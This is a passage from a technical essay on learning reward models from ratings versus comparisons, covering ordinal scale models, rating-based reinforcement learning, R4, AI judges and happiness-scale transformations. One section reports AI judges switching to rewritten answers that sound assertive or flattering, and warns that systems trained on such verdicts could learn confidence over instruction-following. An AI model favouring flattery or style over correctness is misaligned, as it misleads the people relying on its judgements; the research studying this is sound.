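The quality of a regression is limited by the quality of the ratings it fits. *Poolwise* also compared each HelpSteer2 rater with the others who had scored the same answers, and found a reliability of 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so most answers were near the top of the scale, where raters have little room to distinguish good from excellent.

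### Averaging the scores of an AI judge

Developers can also use a language model to rate answers. Such a judge usually has some probability of giving each possible score, and averaging the scores, weighted by these probabilities, produces a finer rating than taking the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.3, for an average of 7.2. It gives a second answer the same three scores with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 6.7. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so only the averages distinguish them.

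*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Using the most likely score instead of the probability-weighted average lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced so many ties. The average treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, but here that assumption did far less harm than discarding the probabilities.

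### When averages mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make the best-known case against treating ratings as plain numbers. They looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned rating scales of this kind. Every article that analysed ordinal data did this, 68 in all according to *Ordinal Models*. Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings this way can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or put two groups in the wrong order.

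All three errors can occur even when the steps of the scale are equal. Suppose an owner rates two robots without noise, using the cut-points −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The utilities of each robot's runs follow a normal distribution. The steady robot has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The erratic robot has a higher mean, 1.56, but a standard deviation of 2.

| Robot | Mean utility | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating |
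|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 4.00 |
| Erratic | 1.56 | 6% | 9% | 15% | 19% | 51% | 4.00 |

The average ratings don't show the erratic robot's advantage. About half of its runs are above the top cut-point, some far above, but none can be rated higher than 5. If its mean utility were 1.30, its average rating would be 3.85, and the worse robot would appear better. If both robots had a mean utility of 1.00, the erratic one would average 3.67 and appear worse.

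More ratings would not help, since these are the averages that unlimited data would give. Liddell and Kruschke found that combining several rating questions doesn't solve the problem either. They recommend an ordered probit. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) have since published a tutorial on fitting such models with free software, so simplicity is now a weaker argument for averaging.

The errors in the example depend on the two robots having different spreads. With equal spreads, the argument from expected ratings applies, so the averages come out in the right order. But real spreads differ. *Which movie is rated better* (2017) fitted an ordered probit to the star ratings of 30 films, with shared cut-points but a separate mean and spread for each film. The spreads varied considerably. Two films with nearly equal star averages had very different latent means, and in another pair the film with the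 higher star average had the lower latent mean.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend comparing two means only if one set of ratings has at least as large a share at or above every level of the scale as the other. When a pair passes this test, no set of increasing numbers assigned to the levels can reverse the order of the averages. The two robots fail it. The erratic robot gets a 3 or lower more often than the steady one (30% against 16%), but it also gets a 5 more often, so the order of their averages depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Counting a 5 as 6 puts the erratic robot ahead by 4.51 to 4.16, while counting a 1 as −2 puts the steady robot ahead by 4.00 to 3.82.

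The ordered probit would identify the better robot here, but only because the utilities are normally distributed. The ratings can't show how far above the top cut-point the 5s lie, so the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution the model assumes. If every run rated 5 were worth 1.75 to the owner, the same ratings would mean an average utility of 0.86 for the erratic robot and 1.00 for the steady one. Using an ordered probit instead of the average therefore replaces an assumption about the steps of the scale with one about how utilities are distributed beyond its ends.

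### Does modelling the scale improve reward models?

The problem is milder for reward models because they predict the rating of one answer at a time. If raters are about equally noisy on every answer, the expected rating rises with utility, so plain regression should rank the answers correctly. Tests such as RewardBench check only the ranking, so an ordered model has little room to improve on regression there.

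The most direct experiment would train one network twice on the same ratings, once by plain regression and once with a model of the scale. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did only the second kind of training. It used 186,000 answers from real conversations with chatbots. A language model inferred each user's satisfaction from their next message and gave the answer one of four levels: rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. These are ratings of single outputs, although no user chose a number. *WildReward* trained its reward model to predict whether each answer's level was above 1, above 2 and above 3, which avoids assuming equal steps between levels.

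Peng and colleagues compared their reward models with eight released ones, which had mostly learned from comparisons. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more stylish wrong one, their larger model scored 69.7% and the best of the eight scored 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. They also used it to train a language model, whose average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with one of the other reward models raised the average to 60.4. These gains are useful, but the reward models learned from different data, so the gains may have nothing to do with how the method treats the scale.

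The assumption of equal steps also returns when the model is used. Peng and colleagues compute the final reward as the expected level, a weighted average of the numbers 1 to 4. They originally sorted the messages into five levels, then dropped the neutral middle one, so the step from "correction" to "positive engagement" skips a level. The reward still counts it as one step, like the others.

Graded comparisons have been tested more fairly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both include comparisons of two answers on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They apply the ordered logit to the difference between the two answers' rewards and learn the cut-points along with the reward model. The alternatives use numbers that a developer picks by hand. One requires a larger gap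 in reward when the rater's preference is stronger, another gives strong preferences more weight in training, and a third turns each level into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each dataset with each method. The table gives the average accuracy over these six cases.

| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
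| Learned cut-points, symmetric around zero | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Learned cut-points, no symmetry required | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Hand-picked gaps | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Hand-picked weights | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Hand-picked probabilities | 59.9% | 73.8% |

The symmetric version assumes that "A is much better" and "B is much better" express equally strong preferences. It has the highest average on both tests, by 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points. But learning the scale from data evidently doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The symmetric version beat the best hand-picked method in only 7 of the 12 individual results, and without the symmetry assumption, the learned cut-points did worse than hand-picked gaps or weights.

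It helped more with predicting how strong a preference the rater would report. On 448 new pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to reward models already trained with hand-picked numbers, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. They also report that when their method ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in reward was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. That comparison is hard to interpret because the unit of reward is arbitrary and their method penalises large cut-points, which tends to keep the unit small.

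*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* starts from about 130,000 ordinary comparisons, without ratings or grades. Its reward model assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the better answer gets the higher score. Training the same network with the Bradley–Terry model instead lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%. On a separate test of role-playing answers, the new method scored 64.3%, against 63.5% for Bradley–Terry and 64.2% for a version of it that requires a minimum gap in reward. Labelling individual answers as good, normal or bad, in effect a three-level rating, raised the new method's score to 65.4%. When the training data also included general comparisons, the labels raised the score from 68.1% to 70.2%. On this test, adding a few coarse ratings helped more than changing the model of comparisons.

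Hand-picked numbers can work well if they mean what the developer assumes. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) converted each level of a graded comparison into a fixed number between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first answer. A label of 0.8 counts as 80% of a vote for the first answer and 20% of a vote for the second. They simulated the labels with a strong reward model. Using five levels instead of a plain choice between two answers raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. Most of the gain came from allowing ties, since three levels already reached 80.2% and 85.8%. Accuracy hardly changed on new pairs from the training dataset.

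In this simulation, the labels matched the simulated shares on average, so the numbers were right by design. To get the same match with human raters, Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This resembles defining a 4 as a run worth 5 to 10 euros. Such a definition would justify using the numbers directly if raters can estimate what other people would prefer, which is a different task from reporting their own preference.

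## The view that only the order should be used

The steady robot and the erratic robot had equal average ratings, but counting a 5 as six points gave the erratic robot the higher average. A method that uses only the order of the levels avoids this problem. Changing the numbers 1 to 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, or to any other increasing series, still leaves every run rated 4 above every run rated 3. Nobody has to decide whether the steps are equal, because no calculation depends on their size.

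Some researchers apply this idea by still collecting ratings but ignoring the distances between levels. Others ask raters for comparisons instead, which don't use levels.

### Bands set by counting

White and colleagues' method, rating-based reinforcement learning, trains a neural network to predict the reward of each step in a short clip of behaviour. It adds up each clip's predicted rewards and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then assigns each rating level a band of this range.

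The bands can have different widths, because the method sets their boundaries by counting. Suppose a person has rated three clips "bad", five "ok" and two "good". The method sorts all ten from lowest to highest predicted return, then puts the first boundary halfway between the third and fourth clips and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. Each band then holds as many clips as the person gave that rating, but some clips may be in the wrong band, and training has to correct that.

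The model gives each level *i* a probability that depends on the predicted return *R* and on the boundaries of that level's band, *B*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ₊₁:

Q(*i*) ∝ exp(−*k*(*R* − *B*ᵢ)(*R* − *B*ᵢ₊₁))

The constant *k* represents how consistently the person rates. The exponent is positive inside the band, where one bracket is positive and the other negative, and it is negative outside the band. The loss for a clip is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating.

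With five equal bands and *k* = 30, the middle rating's band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. For a clip with that rating, the model gives the correct rating a probability of 62% at a predicted return of 0.50 but only 51% at 0.58, although both returns are in the correct band. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the clip's predicted return to the centre of the band. The exponent equals *k* times the square of half the band's width, minus *k* times the squared distance from the band's midpoint, so it falls as the predicted return moves away from the midpoint. In the top and bottom bands, which have a neighbour on only one side, training moves the predicted return towards the end of the range.

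Kharyal and colleagues object that this can rule out the person's true reward function, which doesn't minimise the loss if all the "ok" clips are really a little better than the centre of their band. The ordered logit also makes a middle rating most probable at the centre of its band, but a full posterior still gives other reward functions some probability, whereas White and colleagues train for the best fit.

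*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* objects instead that cross-entropy treats the levels as separate categories and ignores their order. This is only partly right, because the bands are in order and so bigger misses have a higher loss. In the five-band example, a clip with the top rating has a loss of 1.7 if its predicted return is 0.7, one band too low, and 19.5 if it is 0.1.

The method's results also depend on settings that a developer must choose. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested different settings using simulated ratings. On a four-legged walking task with six levels, increasing *k* from 0.1 to 1 raised the average score from 228 to 478, though scores varied widely between runs. On a running task with two levels, changing the mathematical function inside the network's units raised the score from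 130 to almost 300.

### Ratings against comparisons, with people

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated tasks. Seven taught a two-legged "cheetah" to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order.

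Agents trained on ratings did better than agents trained on comparisons in the swimming task and about as well in the running task, although one participant's ratings produced a running agent that failed outright. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. In the running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because many pairs of clips looked almost alike. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and felt more successful with ratings, but they liked the two equally.

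The participants could choose only between two levels, "good" and "bad". A two-level rating carries no more information than a comparison, so the study supports the claim that ratings are quick and easy but doesn't test whether a finer scale is better. There is less evidence on that question. One of the researchers rated the running task three times with each scale from two to eight levels, and scales of three to seven levels worked better than those of two or eight. With simulated ratings, more levels improved the results for a two-legged walker but worsened them for a four-legged one. Rose and colleagues attribute such declines to unbalanced ratings. An untrained agent produces mostly poor clips, so some levels of a fine scale have almost no examples.

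### R4: ranking one trajectory from each level

Kharyal and colleagues designed R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL) to avoid using bands. It draws one rated trajectory at random from each level. With five levels, this gives five trajectories whose returns should increase with their ratings. The network predicts the rewards along each trajectory and adds them up, giving later rewards less weight. R4 then ranks the five predicted returns from 0 to 4 and numbers the rating levels the same way. Its loss is the average squared gap between rank and rating number. It repeats the draw 64 times for each update to the network.

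Ordinary ranks wouldn't work here because a small change to the network usually leaves them all unchanged, so they don't show which way to adjust it. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which shift gradually as the returns change. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while the paper's example soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Less smoothing brings the soft ranks closer to the ordinary ones.

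The paper illustrates the loss with three trajectories rated 1, 2 and 0, whose predicted returns have ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The second trajectory is in the right place, but the first and third have swapped:

loss = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Training raises the first trajectory's return relative to the third's until the first is higher, and the loss falls to zero. The loss doesn't push trajectories with the same rating towards the same return, so a good 4 can keep a higher return than a poor 4.

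Kharyal and colleagues prove that, when ratings contain no errors, this loss is *complete*, meaning that it allows every reward function that preserves the ratings' order, including the rater's own, and *minimal*, meaning that it allows no others. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the rater's reward function and that the ranks are exact. A second version allows each soft rank to be off by up to 0.39 of a place when there are five levels.

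The set of allowed reward functions may be very large. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner gives a 5 to a four-minute run with no breakages, a 3 to a six-minute run that broke one cup, and a 1 to a ten-minute run that broke two. Every pair of positive penalties, *a* per minute and *b* per breakage, puts these runs in the right order, so R4's loss is zero for every such pair. A rating for a ten-minute run with no breakages would narrow the set. If she gave it a 2, its penalty would have to be larger than the six-minute run's, so 10*a* would exceed 6*a* + *b*, and *b* would be less than 4*a*. Many reward functions would still satisfy that inequality, and which of them the network learns depends on details of the training, such as its starting weights.

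When the ratings are noisy, R4 also moves closer to the plain-number view and is no longer fully protected from unequal steps. Kharyal and colleagues show that the best rank for a trajectory is then its expected rating, and that R4 recovers the right order if better trajectories have higher expected ratings. But an expected rating is an average of the level numbers. If the owner's ratings are noisier for some runs than for others, the order of these averages can depend on whether a 5 counts as five points or six, as it did with the two robots.

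### How R4 performed

The cleanest test used simulated ratings and replaced White and colleagues' loss with R4's, keeping everything else the same. In a running-robot task with six rating levels, the agent trained on R4's reward function had a final average return of 3,638, against 1,746 for rating-based reinforcement learning. The other two tasks used four levels. In one, an arm reaching for a target, R4 scored −20 and rating-based reinforcement learning scored −39, where 0 would be perfect. In the other, balancing a double pendulum, the final scores were close, but R4 learned faster. R4 was also less affected by rating errors in the pendulum task. With 80% of the ratings moved up or down by one level, it did about as well as rating-based reinforcement learning with 10% moved.

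Kharyal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the agent received feedback while learning. They added PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from comparisons. The table shows the average final return, with the best of those three in the last column.

| Task | R4 | Rating-based RL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
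| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 did much better than the comparison methods, but the simulated rater used 13 to 17 bands at the start and at least 10 later, rather than five. Every method received the same number of answers, although each comparison requires watching two trajectories. R4 also used its own method of choosing clips and collected more feedback early in training. Kharyal and colleagues removed both features in three tasks, and R4 did about as well in two of them.

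They also tested R4 with eight people. Seven rated clips of the reaching arm, and six rated clips of a hopping robot. The researchers used 100 of each person's ratings per task. Participants chose their own number of levels, could add a lower level if they saw a worse clip, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some levels contained only one clip. R4 still beat rating-based reinforcement learning in both tasks, with average returns of −28 against −45 for the arm and 1,410 against 724 for the hopper. It did only slightly worse with these ratings than with simulated ones.

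Because R4 trains a separate reward function for each person, a participant with 4 rating levels and one with 12 never have to share a scale. The study is weaker evidence that R4 recovers what people want, because the instructions told participants which behaviours were better and worse, and the scores measure success as the task's designers defined it. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under that definition. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign of preferences that the designers' reward function misses, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

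Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. The first three participants did not answer it because the researchers added it partway through the study. The low average shows that rating was easy, but not that it was easier than comparing, since nobody in the study made comparisons.

### The case for comparisons

Raters don't have to keep a standard in mind when they make comparisons. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) cites earlier findings that comparisons are simpler than absolute scores and that different people's answers agree more often. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published work on choosing between ratings and comparisons favours comparisons. This work includes a proof that ordering items can take many more answers with ratings than with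 comparisons.

Comparisons have their clearest advantage when a rater gives everything the same score. If the owner gives every run a 5, her ratings don't show which runs she prefers, so R4 has no order to learn from. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) analyses a mathematical case of this kind, where the task is to locate the centre of a bell curve from random samples and samples closer to the centre are better. If every sample is labelled "positive", the labels add nothing, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. Comparing two samples shows which side of their midpoint the centre is on. With comparisons, halving the error takes only about twice as many samples.

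The same difficulty arises with AI judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare answers directly, it nearly always picked one, and its choices reflected differences in quality that the tied scores had missed.

But comparisons can give better results than ratings even when the ratings put items in the right order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons by AI reviewers matched human scores better than ratings did, but that this advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the scores. The order from the ratings was about as good, but the ratings themselves were too high or too low, which is easier to fix.

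### What comparisons lose

Comparisons can't show whether the winning answer is any good. To recover this information, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes letting people reject all the answers on offer. An answer's reward is then the log odds that a person would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive reward means the answer is acceptable. This works because the rater also judges each answer against a fixed standard, which is in effect a two-level rating.

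Comparisons can also give too much weight to small differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four AI judges, two small and two large. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs taken from a standard test of conversation. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

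A scale that barely distinguishes answers would also produce few switches, so this result alone doesn't show that the scores were better. Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check. When both answers followed all three, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, the judges often preferred it in direct comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they still identified the better one about as often as before.

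These judges were language models, and people may judge differently. But a system trained on an AI judge's comparisons could learn to sound confident instead of following instructions.

Another study of AI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeatedly ran the same comparisons. Two OpenAI models gave the answers in each pair nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose a winner, their choices often changed between repetitions on questions where the scores barely differed. This instability is less harmful than a bias towards assertiveness, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many repetitions will correctly treat two answers as equal if the judge picks each half the time. But a single verdict doesn't show whether the answers were nearly equal or far apart.

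### Collecting both

White and colleagues suggested using ratings for a fast first impression and comparisons to separate items with the same rating. Baur and colleagues' maps of learned rewards give another reason to combine the two, since the rewards learned from comparisons were wrong in different places from those learned from ratings. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave too high a reward to squares that agents merely passed through often.

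A developer can also train on comparisons and still produce scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for computer-generated visual content. Its reward model learns partly from pairs but scores each item alone when it is used to train another system. Sixteen items require 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair were judged in both orders to check that the order of presentation makes no difference.

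Two 2026 papers study how to divide a limited budget between ratings and comparisons from people. Both treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item exactly at the rater's standard, so a thumbs-up means that the real item won. If *θ*ₐ is the utility of item *a* and *θ*₀ is the standard, a comparison of *a* and *b* depends on *θ*ₐ − *θ*_b and a rating of *a* depends on *θ*ₐ − *θ*₀. With two rating levels, this is the ordered-response model with one cut-point. Both papers therefore return to a latent utility to put ratings and comparisons on one scale.

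Fageot and colleagues' model, SCoRa, estimates *θ*₀ along with the utilities. It also accepts finer ratings, but its formula multiplies the utility difference by the rating's numerical value. It therefore uses the spacing between levels, which order-based methods are designed to avoid.

In Fageot and colleagues' first simulations, with 100 items, random questions and equal costs, it hardly mattered whether the budget went to ratings, comparisons or both. They then looked for a realistic setting in which a mixture would do better. They gave the most weight to errors about the best items, raised the cost of comparisons, and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. In one version, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, ratings and comparisons each had two possible answers, and the items fell into five known groups. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation between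 estimated and true utilities was about 0.6 for ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Any split that gave each at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But that budget would have paid for 1,000 ratings per item, which no single rater would give.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, used much smaller budgets. Their task is to pick the best few of 10 to 160 items with a budget equal to four ratings per item. In their main simulations, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is correct 75% of the time and uses one unit of the budget, while a comparison is correct 85% of the time and uses two or three. After each answer, the method updates a posterior over all the utilities, then chooses the question expected to most reduce the risk of selecting the wrong items per unit of budget.

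The method spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually switched to comparisons between items near the cut-off. With ratings alone, the chosen items' shortfall from the true best was 1.3 to 15.9 times that of the full method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when each comparison used two units of the budget. When each used three, the shortfall rose by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the full method, which could switch to ratings, which used fewer units. Spending the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, but usually not by much.

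Goldberger and Rudi also describe initially making the mistake of using a method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty. Such a method rewards learning from ratings how good the items are on average, but this average doesn't help choose the best few, because raising every utility by the same amount leaves the winners unchanged. Comparisons lose the absolute level, but a developer picking the best three of 80 candidates needs it only if they could also reject all 80.

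Neither paper tested its method on people, but Goldberger and Rudi checked what happens when their method's assumptions about the raters are wrong. Making half the raters stricter and half more lenient changed the results little. Errors were larger when the raters' accuracy, 85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons, was higher than the method assumed. The method then put too much confidence in the early leaders, started comparing them too soon and neglected the other items. With 160 items, its shortfall was 74% larger than when it used the correct accuracies.

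## The view that ratings leave the preference undetermined

Goldberger and Rudi could measure the harm done by a wrong assumption because they had simulated the raters and knew every item's true utility. Developers with real ratings don't know the true utilities, and sceptics argue that they often can't infer them from the ratings, however many they collect.

### Two chatbots and a change of scale

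The best-known argument of this kind comes from research on happiness surveys. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) asked when answers on a scale with a few ordered levels show which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that the necessary conditions are unlikely ever to hold. The same problem arises when a developer uses ratings to compare two AI systems.

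Suppose a user rates many answers from two chatbots without noise, using the cut-points −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The utilities of each chatbot's answers are normally distributed, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 for the cautious chatbot, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the bold one.

| Chatbot | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating | Mean of *u* | Mean of e^*u* |
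|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.0% | 8.0% | 64.5% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 3.20 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| Bold | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.65 |

The last column replaces each utility *u* with e^*u*. If the cut-points change in the same way, to 0.22, 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48, every answer stays on the same side of every cut-point, so no rating changes. But when *u* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of e^*u* is e^(μ + σ²/2). This mean is e^0.325 for the cautious chatbot and e^0.5 for the bold one, so the bold chatbot is now better on average.

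Either description could be true of a real user. A novelist who wants plot ideas loses little time on a bad one and may base a book on a brilliant one, so her utilities may resemble the exponentiated ones. Someone who asks about drug doses has no such reason to prefer the bold chatbot, but could still give the same ratings as the novelist.

As with the two robots, an ordered probit would produce a ranking only by assuming normal utilities. Bond and Lang show that such models can't be used to determine which group has the higher mean unless the spreads are exactly equal. With equal spreads, exponentiation would multiply both means by the same factor and preserve their order. Without any assumption about the distribution, the requirement is stricter. Liu and Netzer (2020) explain in *Happy Times* that the better group must have no answers at the lowest level and the worse group none at the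 highest, since nothing limits how bad a 1 or how good a 5 might be. In all nine prominent areas of happiness research that Bond and Lang examined, the data failed to meet the requirements, and transformations they consider plausible reversed the standard findings.

This argument undermines comparisons of averages, and therefore choices under risk, such as picking a chatbot without knowing how good each answer will be. It doesn't affect the order of single answers, because an answer with a higher *u* than another also has a higher e^*u*. The order of the medians doesn't change either. The cautious chatbot's median answer is better on both scales, with a utility of 0.2 against 0 on the first and 1.22 against 1 on the second.

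### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that reversing transformations often exist, but ask how extreme they must be. Suppose the transformation is e^(*cu*), where a larger *c* stretches the top of the scale more. The means of two groups A and B are then equal when

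*c* = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

For the chatbots this gives 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53. At that value, the band of utilities for a 4 is 1.7 times as wide as the band for a 3, which is 1.7 times as wide as the band for a 2. The example above used *c* = 1, which makes the factor 2.7.

These factors compound over a long scale. With eleven levels and *c* = 1, the last step is more than 8,000 times as large as the first. Kaiser and Vendrik tested the effect of relabelling on 557,999 answers to a German life-satisfaction question. No relabelling of the eleven levels could reverse the link between unemployment and lower satisfaction. To reverse the link between income and higher satisfaction, each step had to be 24 times as large as the one below it, and once they controlled for people's other characteristics, no relabelling could reverse it.

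A short scale offers less protection against reversal. In a three-level American survey, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose. The relationship becomes positive if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is about half as large as the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy". When Kaiser and Vendrik matched the three levels to a ten-level scale, they put the ratio of those steps at 0.62, so they concede that a reversal may be plausible, though it would not be statistically significant.

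They report an experiment with five levels, in which the economist Bernard van Praag had 361 people assign numbers to verbal labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". The step from "bad" to the middle label was more than twice as large as the step from "very bad" to "bad", but the top two steps were nearly equal. If the five ratings of the chatbots had these values, the cautious chatbot would still lead, by 0.50 to 0.45.

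Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how uneven a scale is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring levels by the largest value it could have. This measure, *C*, is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. Van Praag's averages give a *C* of about 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to space the levels of an eleven-level satisfaction scale along a line to match how they had used it. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average *C* was also 0.17.

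Relabelling the ratings so that the two chatbots' averages tie requires a *C* of at least 0.25. The least uneven scores that produce a tie are 1, 1.93, 2.25, 3.57 and 5. The average person's *C* is below 0.25, so it is too small to reverse the ranking. But a developer who learns from a single user can't rely on the average. About a third of Kaiser and Lepinteur's respondents wanted exactly equal steps, another third had a *C* below 0.2, and roughly three in ten had a higher *C*. Not all of this last group would favour the bold chatbot, because that also requires the larger steps to be near the top.

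Kaiser and Lepinteur also recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but only about 25% could be reversed with a *C* of up to 0.20. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, almost none of those significant at the 5% level could be reversed within that limit. The relative sizes of estimates were much less secure. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially even when the steps were only mildly uneven. This is a problem for the kitchen robot example, where the owner is already known to dislike both delay and breakages, and the ratings are needed to infer how many minutes of delay the owner would accept to avoid breaking a cup.

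Relabelling gives every answer at one level the same value, whereas Bond and Lang also let values vary within a level. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals highly speculative when they depend only on this variation, because such reversals come from extreme values that nobody has observed. Kaiser and Lepinteur add that discrete and continuous versions of a satisfaction question gave nearly identical results. Extremes deserve more attention with AI systems, because a user may give a 1 both to a useless answer and to one that would have poisoned somebody.

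### Why raters might space the levels evenly

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, offers an explanation for why the steps between ratings would be roughly even. Raters want researchers to understand them, but the scale is vague and they can't discuss what it means, so each looks for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without communicating face the same kind of problem, and the economist Thomas Schelling found that his students most often chose noon at Grand Central Station. Plant suggests that the obvious choice for a rating scale is to let its ends stand for the lowest and highest values that occur in practice, and to space the other levels evenly between them.

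He expects the same behaviour when people rate films or products. If he is right, a step from 2 to 3 means about the same for everyone as a step from 4 to 5. He also rejects the common assumption that differences between raters cancel out in a large sample. Random differences may cancel, but if the typical rater's steps are unequal, the steps in the average will be unequal too.

The evidence for even spacing is stronger than the evidence for shared ends. Kaiser and Lepinteur's respondents spaced their answers almost evenly, but Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups turn happiness into answers in the same way. Ratings of AI pose a further problem for Plant's rule, because the best behaviour that occurs in practice changes with each new model. Two people who learned the scale on different models could both follow the rule and still mean different things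 by a 5.

### Response times as extra evidence

Liu and Netzer look for the missing information in how long people take to answer. People are slower to pick the brighter of two lights when the two are almost equally bright, and slower to choose between two foods they like about equally. Liu and Netzer assume that raters likewise slow down when an item's utility is close to a cut-point. A quick "yes" then indicates a higher utility than a slow one, so response times provide evidence about differences in utility between items that received the same answer.

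Suppose the user only says whether each chatbot answer is acceptable, with a single cut-point at 0. The cautious chatbot gets a "yes" for 66% of its answers and the bold one for 50%. The bold chatbot gets more of the quickest yeses, since 6.7% of its answers lie more than 1.5 above the cut-point, against 0.5% for the cautious one. But it gets as many equally quick noes, while the cautious chatbot gets more yeses than noes at every speed. If equally quick judgements mean that the answers are equally far from the cut-point, the cautious chatbot must have the higher mean. This assumption fails on the exponentiated scale, where an answer that gets a "yes" lies further from the cut-point than one that gets an equally quick "no".

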